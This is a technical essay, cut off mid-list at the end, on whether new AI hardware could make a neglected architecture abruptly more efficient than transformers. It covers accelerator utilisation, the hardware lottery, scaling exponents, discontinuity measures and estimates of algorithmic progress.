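# Whether new hardware could make a neglected AI architecture suddenly far more efficient

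## The question, and the hardware background it needs

Almost every leading AI model is a transformer, a type of neural network that spends most of its computation multiplying large tables of numbers. The chips that run these models, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA and tensor processing units (TPUs) from Google, do this operation far faster than any other. Another type of network might need less computation in total but still run slowly on these chips, because they have little circuitry for the operations it uses. The question is whether a design that performs poorly on a GPU could be more efficient than a transformer on different hardware. If it could, and someone built that hardware, AI might quickly become much cheaper or more capable, and forecasts and laws based on today's computing costs would not have accounted for the change.

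Capsule networks are a real example of a design in this position. They recognise images, and their inventors meant them to handle rotated objects, and the way parts make up a whole, better than earlier networks did. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, reports that two researchers, Barham and Isard, described in 2019 how the operations of a capsule network ran reasonably well on ordinary processors (CPUs) but performed drastically worse on GPUs and TPUs. This did not show whether capsule networks were any good, because speed on a GPU depends on both the design and the chip, and separating their effects requires a second chip.

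### What a neural network computes

An architecture is the pattern of operations that makes up a neural network. The network's knowledge is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in tables. In a typical layer, the computer multiplies a list of D numbers by a table of weights to get a list of F numbers, each a weighted sum of all the inputs. That takes D × F multiplications and about as many additions, or 2DF floating-point operations (FLOPs). Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. If the layer processes B tokens together, their lists form a second table, and multiplying the two tables requires 2BDF FLOPs. This is dense matrix multiplication, where "dense" means that the chip processes every entry, including zeros.

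A transformer is mostly a chain of these multiplications, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*, a survey of the chips in use in 2026. One set of tables turns each token into a query, a key and a value. The attention step then multiplies queries by keys to score how much each token bears on each other token, and uses the scores to mix the values. Another table projects the result, which then passes through a feed-forward block with its own large tables. Small operations on single numbers take place between the multiplications. These include rescaling, adding, and the softmax, which uses exponentials to turn attention scores into proportions.

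Training a network and using it, which is called inference, load a chip differently. In training, developers run text through the layers, measure the error, pass it back through the network and adjust the weights. The chip applies each table to thousands of tokens at once, and Peake puts the whole run for a frontier model at about 10<sup>25</sup> multiply-and-add steps. In inference, reading the user's prompt resembles training because the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together. But the model writes its answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the last, so every step pushes a single list of numbers through every table in the model.

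### Tiles, matrix units and memory

An accelerator is a chip built to run neural networks fast. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025), describes a TPU as basically a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory. GPUs have moved towards the same design.

The tables are too big to fit next to the arithmetic circuits, so the chip works in tiles. It fetches a small block of each table into fast on-chip memory, multiplies the blocks, adds the result to a running total and moves on to the next pair. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, has 132 processors that do this in parallel, each with four matrix units called tensor cores. Tiling is efficient because each number is used in many multiplications once fetched. For 16-bit numbers and an output tile of m by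 n, the textbook's chapter *All About Rooflines* gives mn/(m + n) operations per byte fetched, or 8 for a 16 by 16 tile and 64 for a 128 by 128 tile. An architecture that needs scattered single numbers, or tiny tables, does not benefit from tiling.

An H100's matrix units can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and "everything else" on the chip about 60 trillion, according to Hazy Research (2024), a Stanford laboratory that writes fast code for GPUs. When the matrix units are idle, at most 6% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is in use. NVIDIA's data sheet gives a similar figure of 67 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. (Its headline figure for the matrix units, 1,979 trillion, assumes that half the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern; the rate for dense weights is half that.) The sixteenfold gap is partly due to the shorter numbers that the matrix units handle. In TF32, their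 nearest equivalent to 32-bit arithmetic, the dense rate is about 495 trillion, some seven times the ordinary rate. A design that cannot use the matrix units at all therefore has to need only between a seventh and a sixteenth of the transformer's operations to match its speed.

These are peak rates, and the share of the peak that an architecture achieves is its utilisation. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from its main memory each second, is usually what limits utilisation. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it must do nearly 300 operations on each byte to keep its matrix units busy. Training easily exceeds this because thousands of tokens share each weight, but generating text for a single user requires far fewer operations per byte. For a model with 35 billion weights of two bytes each, the chip spends about 21 milliseconds per token reading weights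 and 0.07 milliseconds on arithmetic. Companies recover much of the lost utilisation by serving many users in one batch. Still, the transformer is poorly suited to today's accelerators when it generates text, and the mismatch has been growing. According to the figures in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), NVIDIA's move from the A100 to the H100 roughly tripled the dense matrix rate but raised bandwidth by only about two thirds.

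### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then at Google Brain, coined the term "hardware lottery" to describe an idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. By her account, researchers invented backpropagation, the method that trains these networks, in 1963 and then reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with the convolutional networks that later transformed image recognition, but wide acceptance took about three decades more. In the meantime researchers had CPUs, which can run any mix of instructions but have limited memory bandwidth, and deep networks quickly used it up. Most of the specialized machines of the 1980s and early 1990s were suited to logic programming, then the popular approach to AI, and the few promising neural-network chips failed for lack of a market. GPUs, which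 were developed for video games, ended the wait. Google used 16,000 CPU cores to classify pictures of cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The episode is good evidence that a change of hardware can make a neglected design the leading one, but it is a single case that Hooker chose knowing how it ended, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. She acknowledges that data points are few, because it is hard to know how a failed idea would have done on different hardware. Her cost figures are more useful for judging the present. When she wrote, a new chip cost 30 to 80 million dollars and took two to three years to develop, and it paid off only if it stayed in use for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore had a strong reason to optimise for models that already had customers.

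Five years later, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025) updated the thesis in *All in on MatMul?*. Both work at Google DeepMind, and their post appeared on 8 October 2025 on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects. They describe a feedback loop in which chips suit certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build chips even more specialised for them. Researchers strengthen the loop by recasting their problems as matrix multiplications, which lets them use decades of existing compiler and chip engineering. Other kinds of hardware face a deadlock, because nobody uses them without support and nobody supports them without users.

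Recent chips show this co-adaptation. Between the H100 and its successor, the B200, the rate of matrix arithmetic rose from 1 to 2.25 quadrillion operations a second, while the number of units that compute exponentials stayed the same. Softmax, which relies on exponentials, therefore became a bottleneck in attention. *FlashAttention-4*, a widely used piece of attention software, works around this by approximating some of the exponentials with a polynomial on units that would otherwise be underused. NVIDIA also changed the hardware. According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), it doubled the exponential rate for key attention instructions in a revised version of the chip, and NVIDIA reports that Rubin, its 2026 design, has two to four times the B200 generation's exponential rate and 22 trillion bytes a second of memory bandwidth.

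Researchers also design architectures to suit existing chips. Hazy Research recommends making the internal memory of a recurrent network (one that reads its input step by step) as large as one of the GPU's processors can hold, and wants to use what it knows about hardware to "design the AI to match". Austin and colleagues recall that the field had several competing architectures five years earlier, and now has mostly the transformer. They add that promising designs routinely fail either because they cannot run efficiently at scale or because nobody puts in the work to make them do so. Linear attention, a variant that needs fewer operations on paper, was held back partly by the second problem. For years it was dramatically less efficient than ordinary attention on real chips, until Hazy Research wrote code that ran it at 215 trillion operations a second on an H100. That improvement came from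 better programming and did not require new hardware.

Another possibility is that matrix multiplication deserved to win. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg report this view, though they do not rely on it. It draws on the "bitter lesson" of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that the methods which make best use of growing computation prevail in the end. Deep learning has scaled very well, so on this view it won "fair and square", and a common platform lets everybody's improvements add up. On its own this argument is somewhat circular, because researchers have lately compared approaches on machines built for matrix multiplication. Austin and colleagues provide a better argument for the same view. Multiplying two N by N matrices takes on the order of N operations for every byte moved, more than almost any other algorithm. Moving data is slow on any conventional chip, so an engineer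 who had never heard of the transformer might well have designed a chip around the same operation. This doesn't refute the alternatives, but it suggests that luck played a smaller part in the lottery's outcome. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws the moderate conclusion that the lottery never proved the alternatives superior, but did determine which ideas could become cheap and convenient enough to dominate. Their dominance then came to look inevitable.

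### The argument in four premises

Forecasts of AI depend heavily on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as developers add computation, data or size. The curves are smooth, which makes extrapolation attractive, but they are also shallow. Citing one of the first, by Kaplan and colleagues, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg report that doubling the computation lowers the error by only around 5%. At that rate, ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would leave about 60% of the original error. Some legislation also uses training computation as a sign of how capable a model is.

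A hardware shift would upset this. The term means a change in the available machines that alters the relative cost of different architectures. A chip that made every network ten times cheaper would not count, because the transformer would keep its lead. The case for taking such a shift seriously has four premises:

1. The trends that forecasters measure describe one co-adapted family of designs.
2. Some neglected design needs far less computation, energy or time for the same ability.
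3. Manufacturers can build hardware that suits this design at scale.
4. The change would come faster than forecasters and regulators can adjust.

If all four are true, trend-based forecasts and compute-based rules could fail together, because both rest on the assumption that a given ability requires a roughly known amount of computation.

The argument needs all of these claims to hold. A better design would have little practical effect without a machine to run it on, and a shift that took fifteen years would show up in the trends like any other progress. The claim that a much better design exists is the hardest to test, because poor results on GPUs and theoretical savings are both very weak evidence. Computing does have precedents for such a large gain. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg cite k-d trees, a way of organising data for finding near neighbours, which brought a speed-up similar to the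 30,000-fold gain from hardware between 1980 and 2020. But they also cite MIT data in which algorithms moved from quadratic to linear running time at a rate of only 0.5% a year, so such a gain can't be counted on for any particular problem.

There are many proposals for new AI hardware. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues for designing algorithms and chips together around the physics of silicon circuits, and Peake counts dozens of chip architectures in serious development, including optical, analogue and brain-inspired ones. Far fewer are in real deployment: GPUs, Google's and Amazon's matrix engines, and the chips of two younger firms, Cerebras and Groq.

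Yazdanbakhsh (2025) notes in *Beyond Moore's Law* that hardware takes two to three years to develop, and its software takes longer to mature, while algorithms often change within weeks or months. There would therefore be some warning of a shift that had to wait for a new chip. There was much less warning with the GPU, because it was already on sale for gaming when researchers tried neural networks on it.

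## What "better" and "discontinuous" mean

An architecture can beat the transformer on operations, time, energy or money, and a design that is ahead on one of these may be behind on another. Time is the easiest to start with. Training an architecture A to a given error on a machine H takes

time = C<sub>A</sub> / (P<sub>H</sub> × u<sub>AH</sub>)

where C<sub>A</sub> is the number of operations that A needs to reach that error, P<sub>H</sub> is the machine's peak rate in operations a second, and u<sub>AH</sub> is A's utilisation on H. A run of 10<sup>21</sup> operations on a chip with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> a second would take about 12 days at full utilisation and 29 days at 40%.

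### When a rival becomes faster

Suppose a rival architecture, B, runs on the same machine. It is faster than A if C<sub>B</sub>/(P × u<sub>B</sub>) is smaller than C<sub>A</sub>/(P × u<sub>A</sub>). The peak rate is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

C<sub>B</sub> / C<sub>A</sub> < u<sub>B</sub> / u<sub>A</sub>

So B's saving in operations has to exceed its loss in utilisation. A hardware shift makes B the better choice only if this condition fails on the old machine and holds on the new one.

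Suppose B needs a fifth as many operations as A but runs at 2% utilisation, against 40% for A. B then takes 4 times as long, because it does a fifth of the work at a twentieth of the speed. If a new machine with the same peak speed lets B also reach 40%, B becomes 20 times faster than it was and 5 times faster than A. Users see only the 5-fold gain, because everybody was using A and the first fourfold improvement only brought B level with it.

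If the new machine also has a different peak, the visible gain is (C<sub>A</sub>/C<sub>B</sub>) × (P<sub>new</sub> × u<sub>B,new</sub>)/(P<sub>old</sub> × u<sub>A,old</sub>). Unusual chips often give up peak rate to get something else. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, compared eight accelerators and put the peak of a chip from Groq at roughly a tenth of the H100's. On a chip with that peak, B running at 40% of peak would be half as fast as A on a single H100, despite B's fivefold saving.

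The faster of two methods on one chip can be the slower on another chip from the same manufacturer. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)*, analyses the fast Fourier transform, a standard scientific calculation that splits a signal into frequencies, at 64-bit precision. A programmer can use the chip's own 64-bit circuits (the native method) or imitate them with many low-precision matrix multiplications. NVIDIA cut the ordinary 64-bit rate of its B300 chip about 30-fold, so the imitation would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on that chip and the native method 116. On NVIDIA's Rubin chip, the native method would take 4.9 milliseconds, and the imitation would be 8 to 11 times slower. These projections are based on operation counts and published peak rates. They favour the imitation, which might be no faster than the native method on a real B300.

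### Break-even on current chips

On an H100, a design that does not use the matrix units cannot exceed 6% utilisation. If the design and the transformer each reach the same share of their maximum rate, the design breaks even when it needs about 16 times fewer operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio from what the circuits can do in each clock cycle. One of the H100's processors can do 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle in its matrix units, and 256 ordinary 32-bit operations.

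The hurdle was the same on the A100, the chip before the H100. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that each operation outside matrix multiplication takes 16 times as long there as one inside it. On the B200, the ratio is 30, by Matsuoka's figures. A neglected design that was just competitive with the transformer on an H100 would therefore be about half as fast as the transformer on a B200.

Sixteen is only a rough figure, because transformers rarely get near the peak either. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, found that training jobs on a group of the company's clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, when 35 to 50% is considered healthy. To match a transformer running at 40%, a design with simple, regular operations that somehow reached its full 6% would have to use only 6 or 7 times fewer operations. A design that ran at a third of the ordinary rate, as in the example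 above, would reach 2% and have to use 20 times fewer.

Published utilisation figures can also be wrong. Engineers usually estimate a model's operations from its design, then divide by the chip's peak rate and the time taken, so overestimating the operations inflates the result. One job on 288 GPUs was reported to have reached 54%, among the best in the fleet, but the chips' own counters indicated 26%, because the software had miscounted the operations of a newer type of model. The counters can also overstate useful work, since they include the zeros that a chip adds to fill out incomplete tiles. This padding adds 2 to 3% on average for large, well-aligned tables but can add more than 50% for tables under 512 entries wide, so utilisation measured this way can be too high for an architecture built from small tables.

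### Operations, parameters and speed

Researchers often report only one measure of efficiency, and their choice can decide which design looks best. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compares the three most common measures: the number of operations, the number of parameters (the weights a network learns) and the speed on a real machine.

One of their comparisons covers an ordinary transformer, the Universal Transformer and the Switch Transformer. The Universal Transformer uses the same weights in every layer, so it has few parameters for its quality, but it still does the arithmetic for each layer and looks poor by operation count. The Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, which has many large blocks of weights but runs only a few of them for each token. It looks wasteful by parameter count but very good by operation count and speed. Anyone who compared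 the three by parameters alone would choose the wrong one to scale up.

A single design can show the same disagreement. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. When the patches grow from 8 to 64 pixels across, the parameters rise by a tenth, from 86.5 to 95.3 million, while the operations fall 84-fold and the time per image 65-fold. (Accuracy is another matter.)

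Operation counts are a better guide than parameter counts, but they can mislead too. Among the image classifiers that Dehghani and colleagues plotted, EfficientNets were among the most accurate for a given number of operations, but Swin Transformers were the most accurate at a given speed on a V100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2017. The designers of EfficientNets had searched for networks with few operations, and found some that the GPU ran at low utilisation. Similarly, splitting a large table of weights into smaller factors can remove 75% of the operations and yet make a network slower, because GPU software runs one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones. By the formula above, utilisation must then have fallen more than fourfold. *The Framework Tax* (2023) makes the same criticism of efficiency research on language models, where operation counts often fail to predict real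 speed.

Speed depends on the chip and the code as well as the design, and Dehghani and colleagues point out that methods that seem fast attract more users and so more tuning. Speed shows which design to use today, while the number of operations gives some idea of how a design might run on another machine. Judging the effect of a hardware shift requires both measures and an explanation of the gap between them. B might be slow because of careless code, which a programmer can fix, or because its operations have to wait for each other, in which case a chip with more arithmetic circuits won't help much.

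### Time, energy and money

The formula gives chip time. Multiplying chip time by the chip's power gives energy, and multiplying it by the chip's hourly cost gives money, so which of two machines is better can depend on whether we compare time, energy or money. Golden and colleagues found that Groq's chip did a small matrix multiplication 14 times faster than an H100, but drew up to 19 times as much power as other chips on that operation. If both figures applied to the same multiplication and the same rival, Groq's chip would finish first but use about a third more energy.

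Energy per token also depends on how busy the machine is. Cerebras makes a processor from a whole wafer of silicon. In a test with a small language model, this processor took 23% of the H100's time per token. But when idle it draws 80% of its maximum power, compared with 20% for the NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, so it has to be busy about a third of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. The best machine also depends on the workload. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Cerebras offered the best trade-off between energy and delay with few simultaneous users, but other chips did better as the batch size grew.

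A price cut is weak evidence of a new architecture, because competition and cheaper hardware also lower prices. NVIDIA cites April 2026 benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which a B200 generated text for about 2 cents per million tokens and an H100 for 9 cents. This 4.5-fold fall in cost is twice the rise in the peak matrix rate, although the two chips ran different software. Prices to customers have fallen faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance drops 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

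Elapsed time is partly under a developer's control, because spreading a training run over more chips finishes it sooner for roughly the same total chip time. This has mattered more as runs have got longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that the time frontier language models spend in training has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense. More chips can't speed up a design that must perform its steps one after another, so such a design could use few operations and little energy and still take too long.

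### Measuring a jump in years

Whether a fivefold gain is abrupt depends on how fast the field was already moving. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines a discontinuity as progress far above the earlier trend and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. A jump of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of at least 100 years is large. The researchers call a jump "robust" if they judge it a clear break from a well-established trend, since a departure from a few scattered data points proves little.

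AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time prevents a long pause followed by a catch-up from counting as a discontinuity.

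Grace's team examined 38 trends and found a jump of at least 10 years of progress in 20 of them. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and *The search for discontinuities*, a summary of the project, lists another five that caused moderate, robust jumps. The team picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these numbers are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. AlexNet, the GPU-trained network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, did not produce a 10-year jump, although the team had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

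The size of a jump depends on what is measured and how the earlier trend is drawn. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already bending upwards.

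For a quantity that grows by a constant factor each year, a gain converts into years as

years = log(gain) / log(yearly growth factor)

Effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, is the trend that matters most for capability. It has grown about 12-fold a year if physical computation has grown fourfold and algorithms have improved threefold. The threefold figure is rounded from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, now estimates that physical computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would raise the total to about 14-fold.

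Chips themselves improve much more slowly. Epoch AI puts the growth in performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4-fold for energy efficiency, and the group's more recent page, *AI energy use*, has roughly the same rate. The same gain is worth very different numbers of years on these trends:

| Trend | Yearly growth | A 10-fold gain | A 100-fold gain | Gain worth 10 years |
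|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 12-fold | 0.9 years | 1.9 years | 62 billion-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years | 11.5 years | 54-fold |
| Energy efficiency of chips | 1.4-fold | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | 29-fold |

The fivefold gain in the earlier example would equal about eight months of growth in effective compute. Even a 100-fold gain would fall far short of AI Impacts' standard for a moderate discontinuity, though the same gain in energy efficiency would meet it. The standard is too coarse for a field that moves this fast, because a jump equal to one or two years of progress could still upset a forecast or a company's plans.

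These conversions are not very sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for improvements in algorithms and data together, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. Across that range, with computation growing fivefold a year, a 10-fold gain is worth between five months and a year. A slowdown in spending would matter more. If developers stopped raising their budgets, computation would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. At the older rate of algorithmic progress, effective compute would then grow about fourfold a year, and a 10-fold gain would be worth 1.6 years.

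### A multiplier or a better exponent

So far, B's saving has been a fixed amount, measured at a single target error. Dehghani and colleagues warn that a method that reaches one accuracy twice as fast as another may take longer to reach a slightly higher accuracy, or may never reach it. In one of their examples, a shorter training schedule for an image network was ahead at first but levelled off at a clearly worse result.

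Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, allow for this by making the compute-equivalent gain a function of scale, f(C), so that B needs C/f(C) operations to match what A achieves with C. If f is constant, B provides a one-time multiplier. They estimate that mixture of experts roughly fits this case, with a gain of about 2 over a dense transformer. If f rises with C, developers with more computing power gain more from B. Their experiments suggest that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced, grew with scale in this way.

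The difference follows from the form of a scaling law. Suppose that A's error, above a floor that no model can get below, is a × C<sup>−α</sup>, and that B's is b × C<sup>−β</sup>. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)<sup>1/β</sup> × C<sup>1 − α/β</sup>

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so f is constant. B's line is then parallel to A's on a graph with computation on a logarithmic axis. If β is larger than α, B's line is steeper and the gain keeps growing as C increases.

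A small difference in exponents can produce a large difference in efficiency as C grows. If α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, which are invented values of a realistic size, the gain is proportional to C<sup>0.2</sup>, so it rises 1.58-fold with every tenfold increase in C. If B needs 5 times as many operations as A at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, about the scale of a small experiment, it matches A at about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> and needs 8 times fewer operations than A by 10<sup>26</sup>.

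Since C<sub>A</sub>/C<sub>B</sub> equals f(C), the switching condition becomes f(C) > u<sub>A</sub>/u<sub>B</sub>. A better exponent can satisfy this condition without new hardware if developers train at a large enough scale. In this example, B would overcome a 16-fold handicap on the H100 at about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and a new chip would make the switch happen sooner. If B's advantage were only a multiplier, B would stay behind at every scale until the hardware changed.

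The two cases also differ over time. After a one-time multiplier, progress returns to its old rate from a higher level. With the exponents above and fivefold growth in B's training computation each year, B's gain would grow by about half every year. Past technologies have shown both a jump and faster progress afterwards. AI Impacts found that a new superconductor in 1987 raised the highest working temperature by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and that the yearly improvement went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

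Exponents are hard to measure, however, because researchers usually have to extrapolate from small scales. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations and extended the results to 10<sup>23</sup>. If B's true exponent in the example were 0.095 instead of 0.10, its gain between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> would grow 18-fold instead of 40-fold, and it would end up less than 4 times better than A. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse at small scale but better at large scale, so researchers would reject them after small tests. Hardware that suits B poorly makes that mistake more likely, because at 2% utilisation against 40%, each operation in a large test of B takes 20 times as much chip time as in a test of A.

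## Whether measured AI progress describes only one family of designs

Forecasters often rely on the estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. The data behind this estimate cover a period in which the leading language models changed architecture once, when transformers replaced LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, in 2017 and 2018. Nearly every leading model since then has been a transformer. If most of the measured progress came from that switch and from later work on transformers, the trend is poor evidence about any other design.

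### The 22,000-fold estimate

Epoch AI based the figure on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Anson Ho and his co-authors fitted a scaling law, adding the assumption that each parameter and each token of training text counts for more over time, at a constant exponential rate. If a newer model had a lower error than an older one with the same size and amount of data, they counted the difference as algorithmic progress. Over the whole period, this comes to a 22,000-fold saving in computation. One version of the paper gives a wide 90% interval for the halving time, about 2 to 22 months.

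The method also assumes that all companies have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the quality of algorithms varies between companies, and that companies choose how much data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' contribution to the data and so understates algorithmic progress. The fit overstates progress if companies with better algorithms use less data because they need less.

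Whitfill does not know which effect is larger, but has one piece of evidence that the estimated rate of progress is too high. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent relating error to data is about 0.37, while Epoch AI's fit gives about 0.04. The method divides by this exponent to get the yearly rate, so the estimate could be about nine times too high. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

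A ninefold correction is probably too large, though. Applied to the whole estimate, it would reduce the 22,000-fold saving to about threefold, and direct experiments have found larger savings even in tiny models.

### Many small changes and a large one

Gundlach and colleagues ran those experiments to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold saving. They began with ablations, which involve replacing one component of a system with an older version to see how much it contributed. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much computation it needed to reach a fixed error.

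| Newer choice, and what it replaced | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block, not after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal codes for a token's position | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, functions applied between matrix multiplications | 1.17-fold |
| A different schedule for the size of the training steps | under 1.05-fold |

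The gains from individual components do not multiply. The researchers reverted four components together to recreate an early transformer. They expected a 3.55-fold loss based on the separate results, but measured a 1.33-fold loss. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in the original. An ablation can therefore exaggerate a component's value, because the rest of the system has since changed to suit it.

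At this small scale, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer. Adding generous estimates from the literature for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts raised the total gain to only 76-fold, about 1/290 of Epoch AI's figure.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, subtracted the error that no model can avoid, and fitted a power law to each family. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the fits beyond the experiments to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. With these exponents, the gap almost doubles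 each time the LSTM's computation grows tenfold.

The early transformer had an exponent of 0.089, only 0.004 away from the modern transformer's, so the later refinements had hardly changed the slope. Taken at face value, that difference would amount to about a factor of two at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, while the difference between the LSTM and the modern transformer would amount to a factor of more than 300.

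The other change that depended on scale was in how developers divided computation between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, showed that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, this correction increased efficiency 3.7-fold at the computing budgets of 2023, compared with 352-fold for the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

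Together with the smaller changes, this brings the total gain to 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, and the new architecture alone makes up 72%. Better data and inventions that the researchers did not test may explain the 6.5-fold gap between this total and Epoch AI's figure.

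The share is more dependable than the total. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper, gave a share of 91% for 2025 computing budgets when it announced the first version. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published at ICML 2026 has a total of 6,930-fold and a share close to 90%. The total later halved, but the share barely changed. The total is also very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. If that gap were 25% larger or smaller, with the measured error at 10<sup>16</sup> operations unchanged, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

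### What the switch to transformers implies

If this reconstruction is roughly right, one change of architecture produced most of a decade's algorithmic progress, even though the trend looks like a steady stream of inventions. Steve Byrnes (2026) explains why with a hypothetical case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only made it larger, and that the larger scale had increased its lead over the LSTM tenfold by 2025. Epoch AI's method would count that increase as new algorithmic progress, although the algorithms had not changed since 2018.

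The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers of the same scale, over which the advantage stays twofold. This supports the first premise. The eight-month halving time largely reflects how much more efficient one family of designs has become than its predecessor, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts such effects as weak evidence against projecting past progress forward.

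The same experiments count against a strong version of the hardware lottery. *The Giant Hippocampus* draws on *The Hardware Lottery* to call the transformer "the path of least resistance rather than the principled choice". An LSTM leaves much of a GPU idle because it has to finish one token before it starts the next. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours, so their figures exclude that idle time. On a machine that ran both designs at the same utilisation, the transformer would still have needed many times less computation. GPUs widened the transformer's lead by also running it faster.

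### Limits of the LSTM comparison

The researchers chose a plain, single-layer LSTM to represent good practice before the transformer. They also tested a two-layer version and found it worse at every size. Because they left out later improvements to recurrent networks, their comparison of an old recurrent network with a modern transformer doesn't isolate the effect of using recurrence instead of attention.

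Both models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, and the LSTM's error signal travelled back over 32 of them at a time, which may have hurt its performance. The short sequences could also have hurt the transformer, since Kaplan and colleagues attributed its better scaling to its use of long contexts.

The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs. Ho accepts that scale-dependent gains probably explain much of the measured progress, but he distrusts such a long extrapolation and is unsure that the calculations are right. Models became more capable in 2025 without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data is an easier explanation for this than scale-dependent gains.

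Tuning is a subtler problem, because through it hardware can affect a comparison that seemed to exclude it. Researchers spent years finding good settings for large transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. Similarly, researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was unsuitable for transformers, until others found settings that removed most of its disadvantage. People tune the designs they can train quickly, so some of the transformer's lead per operation may be an indirect result of its speed on GPUs.

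Bad tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. No single choice in the ablations made as much as a twofold difference, and the LSTM was already 7.9 times behind at the easiest target. Other researchers have found gaps of a similar size. Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold at around 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Droppo and Elibol found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech. The direction of the result therefore looks sound, but the 352-fold figure could easily be off by several times.

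### Progress within the transformer family

Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, divides progress since the transformer into five kinds:

- improvements to the core learning algorithm, which he guesses have been worth less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year
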